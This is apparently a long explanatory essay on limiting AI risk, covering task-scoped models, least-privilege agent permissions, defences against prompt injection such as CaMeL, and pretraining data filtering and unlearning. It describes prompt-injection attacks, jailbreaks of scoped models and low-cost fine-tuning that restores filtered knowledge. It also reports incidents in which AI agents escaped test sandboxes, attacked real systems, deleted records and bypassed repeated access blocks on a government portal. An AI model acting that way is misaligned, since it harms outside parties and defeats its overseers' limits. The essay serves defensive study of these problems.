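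The products on sale in 2026 mostly support Gwern's prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic sell general agents that write and run code, and customers evidently value having one system for many jobs. The companies' heavy use of reinforcement learning also fits Gwern's argument. Gwern underestimated how much a system could learn from fixed data, since today's agents gained most of their knowledge in pretraining. But this does little to strengthen the case for tool AI, because a model trained only to predict text can also imitate an agent. Gwern says he thought the danger of agent-like behaviour inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw GPT-3 imitate an agent.

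Drexler was right that a useful agent doesn't have to redesign itself. Companies usually train a new version, test it and replace the old one. But he underestimated the demand for a single system that can move between tasks.

An organisation with one job can still choose a narrow system, whatever others buy. For sorting customer complaints by subject, an agent's ability to browse the web adds risk and no benefit. Competitive pressure is greater where the work is varied and fast, as in software development, and a company there that insists on tools rather than agents may fall behind its rivals.

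### Specialised models can still be general

Many organisations build a model for one field by retraining a general open-weight model. Thomson Reuters, which sells information to lawyers and other professionals, made its two Thomson models in 2026 from Qwen models. Fewer than three dozen engineers and scientists did the work in three months. According to the Thomson Reuters–Imperial research lab, the computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000. That figure doesn't include training the original Qwen models, which was a much larger job.

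In the lab's evaluation, the new model averaged 78.5, just behind Claude Opus 4.8's 79.5 and ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. It improved even on abilities the training hadn't targeted, and only its coding got slightly worse. The training produced a good commercial result, but it didn't make the model narrow. A developer who retrains a model to be better at law has no reason to expect it to become worse at chemistry.

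Specialising a model doesn't remove its agency either. The legal software company Harvey retrained the open-weight model Kimi K3 for long legal tasks and improved the software that lets it carry them out. The result, Harvey Tenet, specialises in one profession but is built to do more work on its own.

### Teaching a general model to stick to its job

A developer can also train a general model to refuse everything outside its job. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), a paper from IBM, compares ways of doing this. It calls the permitted requests the accept set and the examples of unwanted requests the reject set. The ideal model would accept every request in the accept set and refuse all others, including kinds that don't appear in the reject set.

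They drew most of their requests from a public collection of language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, summarising news and working out what a described function would return. They added school mathematics problems and general requests, such as for a recipe. They trained with 2,048 accepted and 2,048 rejected prompts, except when varying the amount of data, and tested on 256 new prompts from each category. The models were versions of Mistral, Granite and Llama, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

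The simplest method was a system prompt, a standing instruction to answer only requests about the permitted tasks and to say "I cannot answer that" to all others. The trained methods also used this prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to give real answers to accepted requests and the fixed refusal to rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model on pairs of these answers, with the real answer preferred for accepted requests and the refusal preferred for rejected ones.

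The fourth method was a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity instead of its text. The researchers averaged the activations in each layer and trained the probe to decide from those averages whether to accept the request. The main model didn't change.

The last method, circuit breakers, changes the activations themselves. Its training reduces two quantities:

*for accepted requests: squared distance between old and new activations*

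*for rejected requests: max(0, cosine similarity of old and new activations)*

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore keeps the model's processing of permitted requests almost unchanged and pushes its processing of other requests away from the original. The model often responds to those other requests by repeating the same word over and over instead of refusing politely. The researchers counted this as a rejection, but a customer might think the product was broken.

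In the main test with several permitted tasks, Yunis and colleagues made two versions of each Mistral system. One accepted six kinds of language task and learned to reject mathematics and program execution, and the other did the reverse. Factual question answering and the general requests were the unseen kinds for both versions. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of permitted requests the system refused (lower is better), and the second is the share of requests of unseen kinds it refused (higher is better).

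| Method | Language tasks permitted | Mathematics and programs permitted |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% / 42% | 16% / 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% / 28% | 0% / 52% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 1% / 54% | 1% / 78% |
| Probe | 19% / 91% | 4% / 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% / 79% | 16% / 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% / 54% | 26% / 64% |

All the trained methods rejected at least 95% of requests of the kinds they had been trained to reject, so a developer who tested only those kinds would have thought the methods nearly equal. The system prompt rejected 70% in one version and 33% in the other. The probe and circuit breakers rejected many more requests of unseen kinds than fine-tuning did, but in most cases they also refused more permitted requests. The averages are rough because they cover only two unseen categories and the results varied widely. Some of the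 general requests may also have resembled the permitted language tasks.

Fine-tuning did worst when the reject set contained only mathematics and programs. The fine-tuned model refused only 28% of requests of unseen kinds, fewer than a model given only the system prompt. This is probably because the examples fit more than one rule. A model that sees only mathematics refused can learn to refuse mathematics, when the developer wanted it to refuse everything except the permitted tasks. If the reject set also contained recipes, poems and news summaries, a model that refused only mathematics would get those examples wrong during training.

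The researchers tested this by adding more kinds of request to the reject set while keeping its total size fixed. Fine-tuning became much better at rejecting unseen kinds. Circuit breakers did well relative to other methods with few kinds, but less well as the variety grew. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples, so a developer with limited time would do better to collect different kinds of request than more of the same kind.

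A model can also learn a job as narrow as summarising news but no other text. Most methods achieved this when the reject set included other kinds of summary. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe if varied examples are available, partly because circuit breakers were hard to tune and small changes in training length could greatly alter the results. Fine-tuning also made the model better at its permitted tasks. However, the probe did poorly on the smallest models, and it adds some computation to every request.

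None of the methods came close to stopping every attack. The researchers tried seven attacks, including a false system prompt, an earlier exchange on a permitted topic and an automated search for wording that worked. As defences, the system prompt and plain fine-tuning performed poorly. The probe and the methods using circuit breakers did better, though the probe again refused too many permitted requests. Fine-tuning and preference training had mainly changed the model's activations near the end of a prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout, which may explain why they were harder to bypass.

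These are small models from 2024, and larger ones may follow a system prompt more reliably. Anyone using a newer model would need to run the same kind of test, with requests unlike any in the training set.

Staying on topic also doesn't guarantee a sound answer. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) studied questions that seem to match a document but that the document doesn't answer, which can lead an assistant to invent something plausible. The study generated more than 10,000 such questions from news articles. A filter for off-topic requests would accept most of them, so a document assistant needs a separate check that its sources contain the answer.

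### Declining a task and being unable to do it

A model that declines to write a poem still has the ability to write one. In the IBM study, removing the system prompt or the probe would leave the original model with all its abilities. The other methods used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so anyone with access to the files could remove the additional weights. A user without that access would need a jailbreak, and the attacks in the study showed that jailbreaks often exist.

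A system is unable to do something only if it lacks the knowledge, the means of acting or a way to express the result. The IBM team's film-review task is simple enough for a small classifier that can output only "positive" or "negative". No prompt can make it write a poem or an exploit, though an attacker might still make it misclassify a review. For tasks that need fluent text, a developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data.

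Bengio and colleagues suggest making narrow agents by training them on limited data or by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's work on one task. They think the risk of losing control of such agents could be acceptably low, although they warn that several narrow agents might collude. Developers should still test for unwanted abilities, because a small model can learn more from the larger one than its task requires.

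The difference matters less when a shop's chatbot runs on a public model, because a person who tricks it into giving coding advice gains nothing that the public model wouldn't have provided. Keeping the chatbot on topic mainly saves the shop money and embarrassment. If the model has unusual abilities or can read private records, the same trick could do serious damage, and trained refusals are a poor main defence.

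Declining off-topic requests also does little about misalignment, because an agent can misbehave while carrying out a permitted task. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that agents built for particular fields broke rules in 20% to 78% of test runs when no software outside the model enforced them. Such agents therefore still need limits on what they can read, run and change.

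## Limiting what an agent can read, run and change

An agent can do damage only through the access it has. The software around the model holds the passwords, controls which tools the model may call and carries out the calls. An email assistant that has no way to delete messages can't delete one, even if a stranger tricks it or the model uses bad judgement. But someone has to set these limits correctly, and an agent needs some access to be useful.

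### Least privilege for an email assistant

Suppose a manager wants an assistant to read each morning's mail, list the messages that need an answer and draft replies to meeting requests. The developer first lists the access these jobs require. The assistant must read recent messages, see when the manager is free and save drafts. It doesn't need last year's mail or a web browser.

Granting only that much can take work, because mail providers often offer broad permissions, such as access to a whole mailbox. The developer can write a small program that holds the broad permission and gives the model one narrow function, such as listing messages from the past day. The model then never handles the password. Security advisers in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also recommend credentials that expire quickly, firm limits on outgoing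 connections and a network divided into separate parts.

| What the assistant might do | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read messages from the past day | Granted |
| See free and busy times in the calendar | Granted, without the titles of appointments |
| Save a draft | Granted |
| Send a message | Only after the manager approves the recipient and the text |
| Delete mail, change forwarding rules, browse the web | No tool provided |

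The agent needs approval to send a message because a sent message can't be taken back. It can save a draft without approval, since asking each time would make the important approvals less reliable. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns that people who face constant requests for approval may start saying yes to everything.

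The model shouldn't enforce these permissions itself. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion piece, borrows three conditions from a 1972 US Air Force study. The component that allows or refuses an action must resist tampering, check every access and be small enough for someone to verify completely. A language model meets none of them. The piece recommends that the model only propose actions, and that a small separate program check each proposal against the organisation's rules and the permissions granted for the task. Verifying that program is worthwhile, but a verified program will still enforce a mistaken rule.

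The same program can log who asked for each action, which model proposed it, what data it used and whether the program allowed it. IANS advises combining the logs from different sessions, since repeated probing may look harmless in any single session. It also advises deciding in advance what behaviour counts as an incident and who will isolate the agent.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

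The finished assistant can still read private mail and, with approval, send messages, which leaves it open to prompt injection. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, gives the example of an email containing an instruction to delete all the user's mail. The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow.

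Vetting users does little good here, because the user is honest and the attacker may never have had an account with the AI company. An agent is also more exposed than a chatbot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a simple chatbot reads only what its user types, while every web page or document an agent opens gives attackers another place to leave instructions.

Training reduces the risk of prompt injection, but a persistent attacker may still succeed. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that even in an isolated environment that permits email, an injected instruction can make the agent send out private data in a plausible message.

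### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tools but has no access to the mail. A quarantined model reads the mail but has no tools, so it can't act on an email telling it to delete everything.

This design still has a flaw. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a reminder, and Bob's address is in the latest email, the quarantined model has to extract the address. A malicious email could make it return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant would send the reminder to the attacker.

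In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presented a system called CaMeL that addresses this flaw. For the reminder, as Willison explains, it would work roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program: fetch the latest email, ask the quarantined model for Bob's address, send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags the contents as untrusted.
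3. The quarantined model returns an address. The interpreter tags this as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule that mail may go only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, it can ask the user.

Hidden text can therefore change a value in the program but can't add a step, and the rules limit what a changed value can do. Debenedetti and colleagues don't consider prompt injection solved, partly because someone has to write and maintain the rules.

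CaMeL applies each rule when the program reaches the relevant step, which may be after a lot of work. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the program before any of it runs. Their example is a security agent that investigates alerts and can cut a suspect computer off from the network. One of its rules is:

*on every path: if the agent cuts off a computer, it has already requested approval*

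A checker follows every path through the program. If one breaks the rule, the system describes that path to the model, which can then add the missing step. The checker caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote for it, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the comparison mainly shows what the extra check is for. The rule only requires the program to request approval, so the approval tool itself has to wait for the answer.

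### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a simulation with 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals. The tasks cover office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. In an attack, one of the agent's tools returns text containing a malicious instruction. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) gives the two standard measures: the share of user tasks completed and the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

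CaMeL blocks attacks very well but often does badly at completing tasks. In a comparison of defences in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack. The SecureClaw system completed 59 and let a small share of attacks through.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, also without attacks. It completed 49 tasks, blocked 26 under its security rules and failed at the other 22 because the program the model wrote didn't complete the task. A stronger model should write better programs, but it may help less with the 26 blocked tasks. These were harmless but broke a rule, so someone may have to change the rule or approve an exception.

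The design also needs more computing because the model processes more tokens (fragments of text). *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

### Teams of agents and agents that use a screen

CaMeL protects a single agent, but many products now have one agent that delegates work to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that the protection can fail when one agent hands work to the next. For example, the main agent may copy text from a database into its instructions to a mail agent. The mail agent trusts its instructions, so it also trusts any copied text that an outsider put in the database. The paper's fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction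 that depends on a tool's output.

One study divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
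| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 withstood every attack without help, so the benchmark can't measure what CaMeL would add to it. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to other attacks, since attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition found weaknesses in every leading model tested. Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so its figure may be low because it was too weak to carry out many of the attackers' instructions.

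The zeros also depend on the interpreter tracking untrusted data correctly, and it can miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets a decision to "pay" and changes it to "wait" only if an email contains a complaint. If there is no complaint, the decision stays "pay" and keeps its trusted tag, even though the email determined the outcome. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this fault.

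On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, putting CaMeL on every agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most of the failures happened because the model had to write its program before seeing any results. If a file is missing, a CaMeL agent can look only where its program already allows, while an ordinary agent can choose somewhere else to look. In some runs, a helper agent returned data for the wrong machine or period, and the main program continued anyway.

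Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. A rule can forbid email to strangers, but the effect of a click at a certain point depends on what the screen shows there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write long programs with branches for whatever might appear. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, the protected version solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The second figure assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt.

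Their design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 29.6 times as many for an agent that consults the planning model at every step. Hidden text couldn't add a step to the program, but a misleading image could determine which planned branch the agent followed, for example if the agent mistook an advertisement for a cookie notice. The extra checks that the researchers tried did not reliably prevent this.

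### Tests that reached the real internet

All these designs depend on the software enforcing the limits its operators think it enforces. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which it did not. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environments connected, and the models broke into real outside systems.

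Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and gained access to a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

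Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Telling a model that it has no internet connection does not block the connection. A tester can check that the connection is blocked before each run by trying to reach an outside address. The error also made the damage hard to trace. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs and missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January.

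Gaps in isolation explain how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures because the models had kept describing the internet as part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the incidents also involved misalignment. Mythos 5 had discounted strong evidence that its surroundings were real. When researchers re-ran parts of the test with clearer evidence, it generally stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

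Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue, so clearer instructions might have prevented that incident.

Such limits would probably have helped less with Mythos 5. In a simulated test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Those two models acted only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on real systems.

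Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. If a task requires the internet, the operator can't disconnect the agent and has to restrict particular sites and actions or rely on the model's judgement.

### The Medicare portal

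The models in Anthropic's four incidents had instructions to attack something, even if the target was fictional. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 had only been asked to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

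The portal had its own access controls, but a flaw in them let the agent through. OpenAI could also have limited the agent, for example by letting it read published pages but not interact freely with other people's servers. That would have made the agent less useful for research, since many public databases require some interaction.

The model's judgement matters here too. According to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*, the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks. A human researcher who met several blocks would normally conclude that the data was off limits. Anthropic thinks its own models are unlikely to behave as they did in the tests if nobody has told them to attack. The Medicare breach involved another company's model, so it doesn't disprove that, but it shows that a harmless task is not a sufficient safeguard.

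OpenAI's records of the agent's actions did not limit the damage. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay in disclosure. To use logs to stop an agent, an operator needs software that reviews them while the agent is working.

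### Do permissions weaken as agents improve?

More capable agents can do longer and more varied work, which requires wider access. An assistant that drafts replies doesn't need a browser, but one that organises a conference has to read websites, write to strangers and pay deposits. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow much of what an attacker would want. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, welcomes designs meant to prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, though customers who bought a general agent may not accept that restriction.

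The other worry is that an agent may find routes that the people setting its limits overlooked. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. Taking away a tool can therefore backfire if training rewards any method that completes the task.

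Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the classical ways of confining a program may not be enough for agents that act strategically and communicate through complex channels. Their guarantee covers only agents arranged in a simple hierarchy. Agents that share files or message each other freely would need further protection.

Strict limits can also interfere less with better models. CaMeL reduced the usefulness of the strongest models less than that of weaker ones, and Foerster and colleagues expect that trend to continue as models get better at planning ahead. An agent can also take on more work without permanent access to everything. The conference organiser could get permission to pay one hotel, up to a fixed sum, until the end of the day. In *Only What You've Signed up For*, no attack succeeded when researchers supplied ideal permissions for each task, even though the attackers could adapt.

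Few users will write those permissions by hand. Nikolaou and colleagues have a model propose rules from the user's request, and ordinary software then checks that each rule refers to real tools and has a valid form. A rule can pass these checks and still allow more than the user intended.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI promised isolated test environments, tighter internet access and more monitoring, along with stricter alignment requirements for its models, according to IT Pro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic likewise regards secure infrastructure as one necessary layer and says that Claude should behave appropriately when the other layers fail. An agent's own behavior matters most in jobs that require dangerous permissions. An agent that maintains a company's servers must be able to shut them down, so the company has to approve each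 shutdown or trust the agent to know when one is needed.

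## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but a model with no tools can still tell its user something dangerous. Data filtering can reduce this risk by removing text about a dangerous subject from the training data. Someone who jailbreaks, steals or downloads the finished model then has much less dangerous knowledge to extract. But the developer has to choose the subject before training starts, and correcting a mistake may mean training the model again.

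### How a developer removes a subject

The developer first defines what to exclude. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose biology related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, which let them publish most of their work. They defined it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that covers topics such as dual-use virology and bioterrorism.

To find the documents to leave out, the team started with a list of keywords, because it had more than 400 million documents, too many to check one by one with a large model. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in. The rest went to a small classifier that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

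The classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, as Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering*. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that removed every document with two listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

A classifier that does well in tests can do badly on real text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of detecting material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules, did best on the test documents. But when the researchers used it to double-check a smaller classifier's decisions, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered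 text. They suspect that the test documents, which other models had written, were too unlike real web pages.

After filtering, the developer trains the model from scratch, usually replacing the removed text with other text to keep the total the same. The developer then tests the model on the removed subject and on everything else. Multiple-choice tests can mislead, because a model may guess well without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

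### What Deep Ignorance found

*Deep Ignorance* tested models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test without visible options. They scored somewhat above chance on the ordinary multiple-choice version, where circuit breakers, which scramble a model's activations on unwanted subjects, worked slightly better than filtering. Filtering did not measurably lower scores on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

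The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 24,000 scientific documents from the removed subject, in two passes. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons also quickly disabled the circuit breakers, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. Honest customers routinely fine-tune models, so they could remove a safeguard by accident.

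Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with a particular paper's summary but not without it. Given the summary, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breakers prevented this, and combining them with filtering gave the best protection overall. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

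O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is a fair point about experts, but a beginner may need the model to explain the paper, and an agent with a browser can find papers its user would not have known to look for. Filtering therefore gives less protection when a model can search the web than when it answers from memory.

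### Filtering viruses out of protein models

A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Most are open-weight, and someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a popular model. Their broadest filter removed the 4.8% of sequences that were viral proteins or their close relatives, while their narrowest removed only the 0.1% that came from viruses that infect humans.

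Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much on this task, but on other proteins they improved almost exactly as much as the unfiltered models.

The filter's effect varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. Performance on mutations hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. A developer worried about influenza would have gained very little from this filter, even though the average result looked good.

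The models also regained the lost performance when Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned them on the missing sequences. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences took the most compute, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The range is wide because the researchers tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning.

### What it costs to undo a filter

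An H100, a common AI chip, can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision used here. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, and Maiwald and colleagues assume 34%. In an hour, one chip therefore does:

*989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3,600 ≈ 1.21 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1.21 exaFLOPs*

Dividing 14 and 24 exaFLOPs by 1.21 gives about 12 and 20 hours. At $4 an hour, the cost is between $47 and $79, calculated from the unrounded figures.

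Undoing the filter took less than half a percent of the compute used to pretrain the model. Pretraining on 315 billion tokens took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

*Deep Ignorance* looks little better on this measure. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of its full fine-tuning runs, which lasted 10,000 steps, would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues say that this isn't much training in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They found that filtering is much harder to undo than the alternatives they tested, but undoing it may still be cheap.

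The sum leaves out the cost of the data. This matters little for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but data could be the main expense for a language model. The WMDP tests and their accompanying document collections cost more than $200,000 to make, and those documents are fairly harmless. O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to collect, though they say the relationship between the effort put into a collection and how much a model learns from it is not well understood.

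It also leaves out the cost of failed attempts and the skill needed to choose the training settings and notice when a run has gone wrong. Coding agents can already do much of this work, so the need for skill is likely to shrink. The attacker also needs access to the weights, which is free for an open-weight model and otherwise requires stealing them or using a fine-tuning service that doesn't check what its customers upload.

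These costs don't include the work of causing harm with the restored model. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well models predict viral proteins, and no test yet converts such scores into the risk that someone will make a dangerous virus. But an attacker might get more for $79 than these results show, because a cheaper method than full fine-tuning may exist.

Researchers disagree about whether missing knowledge will be harder to restore in larger models. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the amount of data needed grew with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that larger language models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more. A developer of a model with hundreds of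 billions of parameters can't safely extrapolate from either study.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that a model has already acquired. This would be much more convenient than leaving the knowledge out of training, since the developer could train one model on everything, see what it can do and then delete the dangerous parts. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations close to a random list of numbers, while the activations for other text stay as they were.

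Unlearning appears to work until someone retrains the model. *Deep Ignorance* and the other filtering studies compare filtering with unlearning largely because unlearning is so fragile. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. Those examples can't have taught the model virology, so RMU must have left the knowledge in place and mostly hidden it, as refusal training does.

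Casper and colleagues likewise describe knowledge as difficult to remove once a model has absorbed it. Newer methods try to erase the knowledge itself. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes earlier failures to training that creates a suppressor on top of the knowledge, which retraining can then switch off. Its method prevents normally inactive neurons from becoming suppressors, and it resisted retraining better than the methods it was compared with. Outperforming other unlearning methods is a low standard, however, and a developer should ask for a comparison with a model that never saw the material.

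### Tolerating mislabelled documents

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous text, and some of it will always be in documents that look harmless. For example, an article on farming may contain a paragraph about engineering viruses for vaccines. A developer who keeps the article risks teaching the model what is in that paragraph, but removing the article also removes its information about farming.

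Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. Their classifier marks the words that belong to the unwanted subject, and the model trains on the rest of the document. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because small models can learn enough of it to measure. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. For the same reduction in medical ability, token filtering also did less damage to the model's ability in biology.

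Selective gradient masking, the method Shilov and colleagues introduced in December 2025, keeps the dangerous documents in training but controls where the model stores what it learns from them. The developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and sorts the documents into three groups:

- Documents that clearly belong to the subject can change only the reserved part.
- For some documents that are clearly about other things, the model runs with the reserved part switched off, so it learns to manage without it.
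- All remaining documents, including any dangerous ones the classifier missed, train the whole model in the normal way.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which deletes what they held.

The method tolerates labelling mistakes because, once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise in the subject, unlabelled documents on that subject mostly change that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. Less of the Spanish leaked into the rest of the model as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

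They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model had less knowledge of biology than models trained with either of two filters. It also retained some of the knowledge of medicine and chemistry that the stricter filter removed. But it learned general subjects about 5% or 6% less efficiently.

Masking did not make the knowledge harder to restore than strict filtering did, but it coped better with bad labels, which may matter more for a large developer that can't check its documents carefully. However, the evidence comes from very small models and harmless subjects, and Shilov and colleagues expect masking to fail, like filtering, when someone supplies the information in the prompt. The model also contains the dangerous knowledge until the developer deletes the reserved weights, so the developer has to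 protect it from theft before then.

### Training a model to be bad at a subject

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on leaving a subject out by teaching the model false information about it. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers with errors, but fine-tuning on the false papers didn't help and often increased the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

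Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with a simpler idea in *DETER*. They filtered out medical documents and trained on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

The table shows how many tokens of fine-tuning on the removed subject each model needed to predict text on that subject as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The two columns come from different models and texts, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

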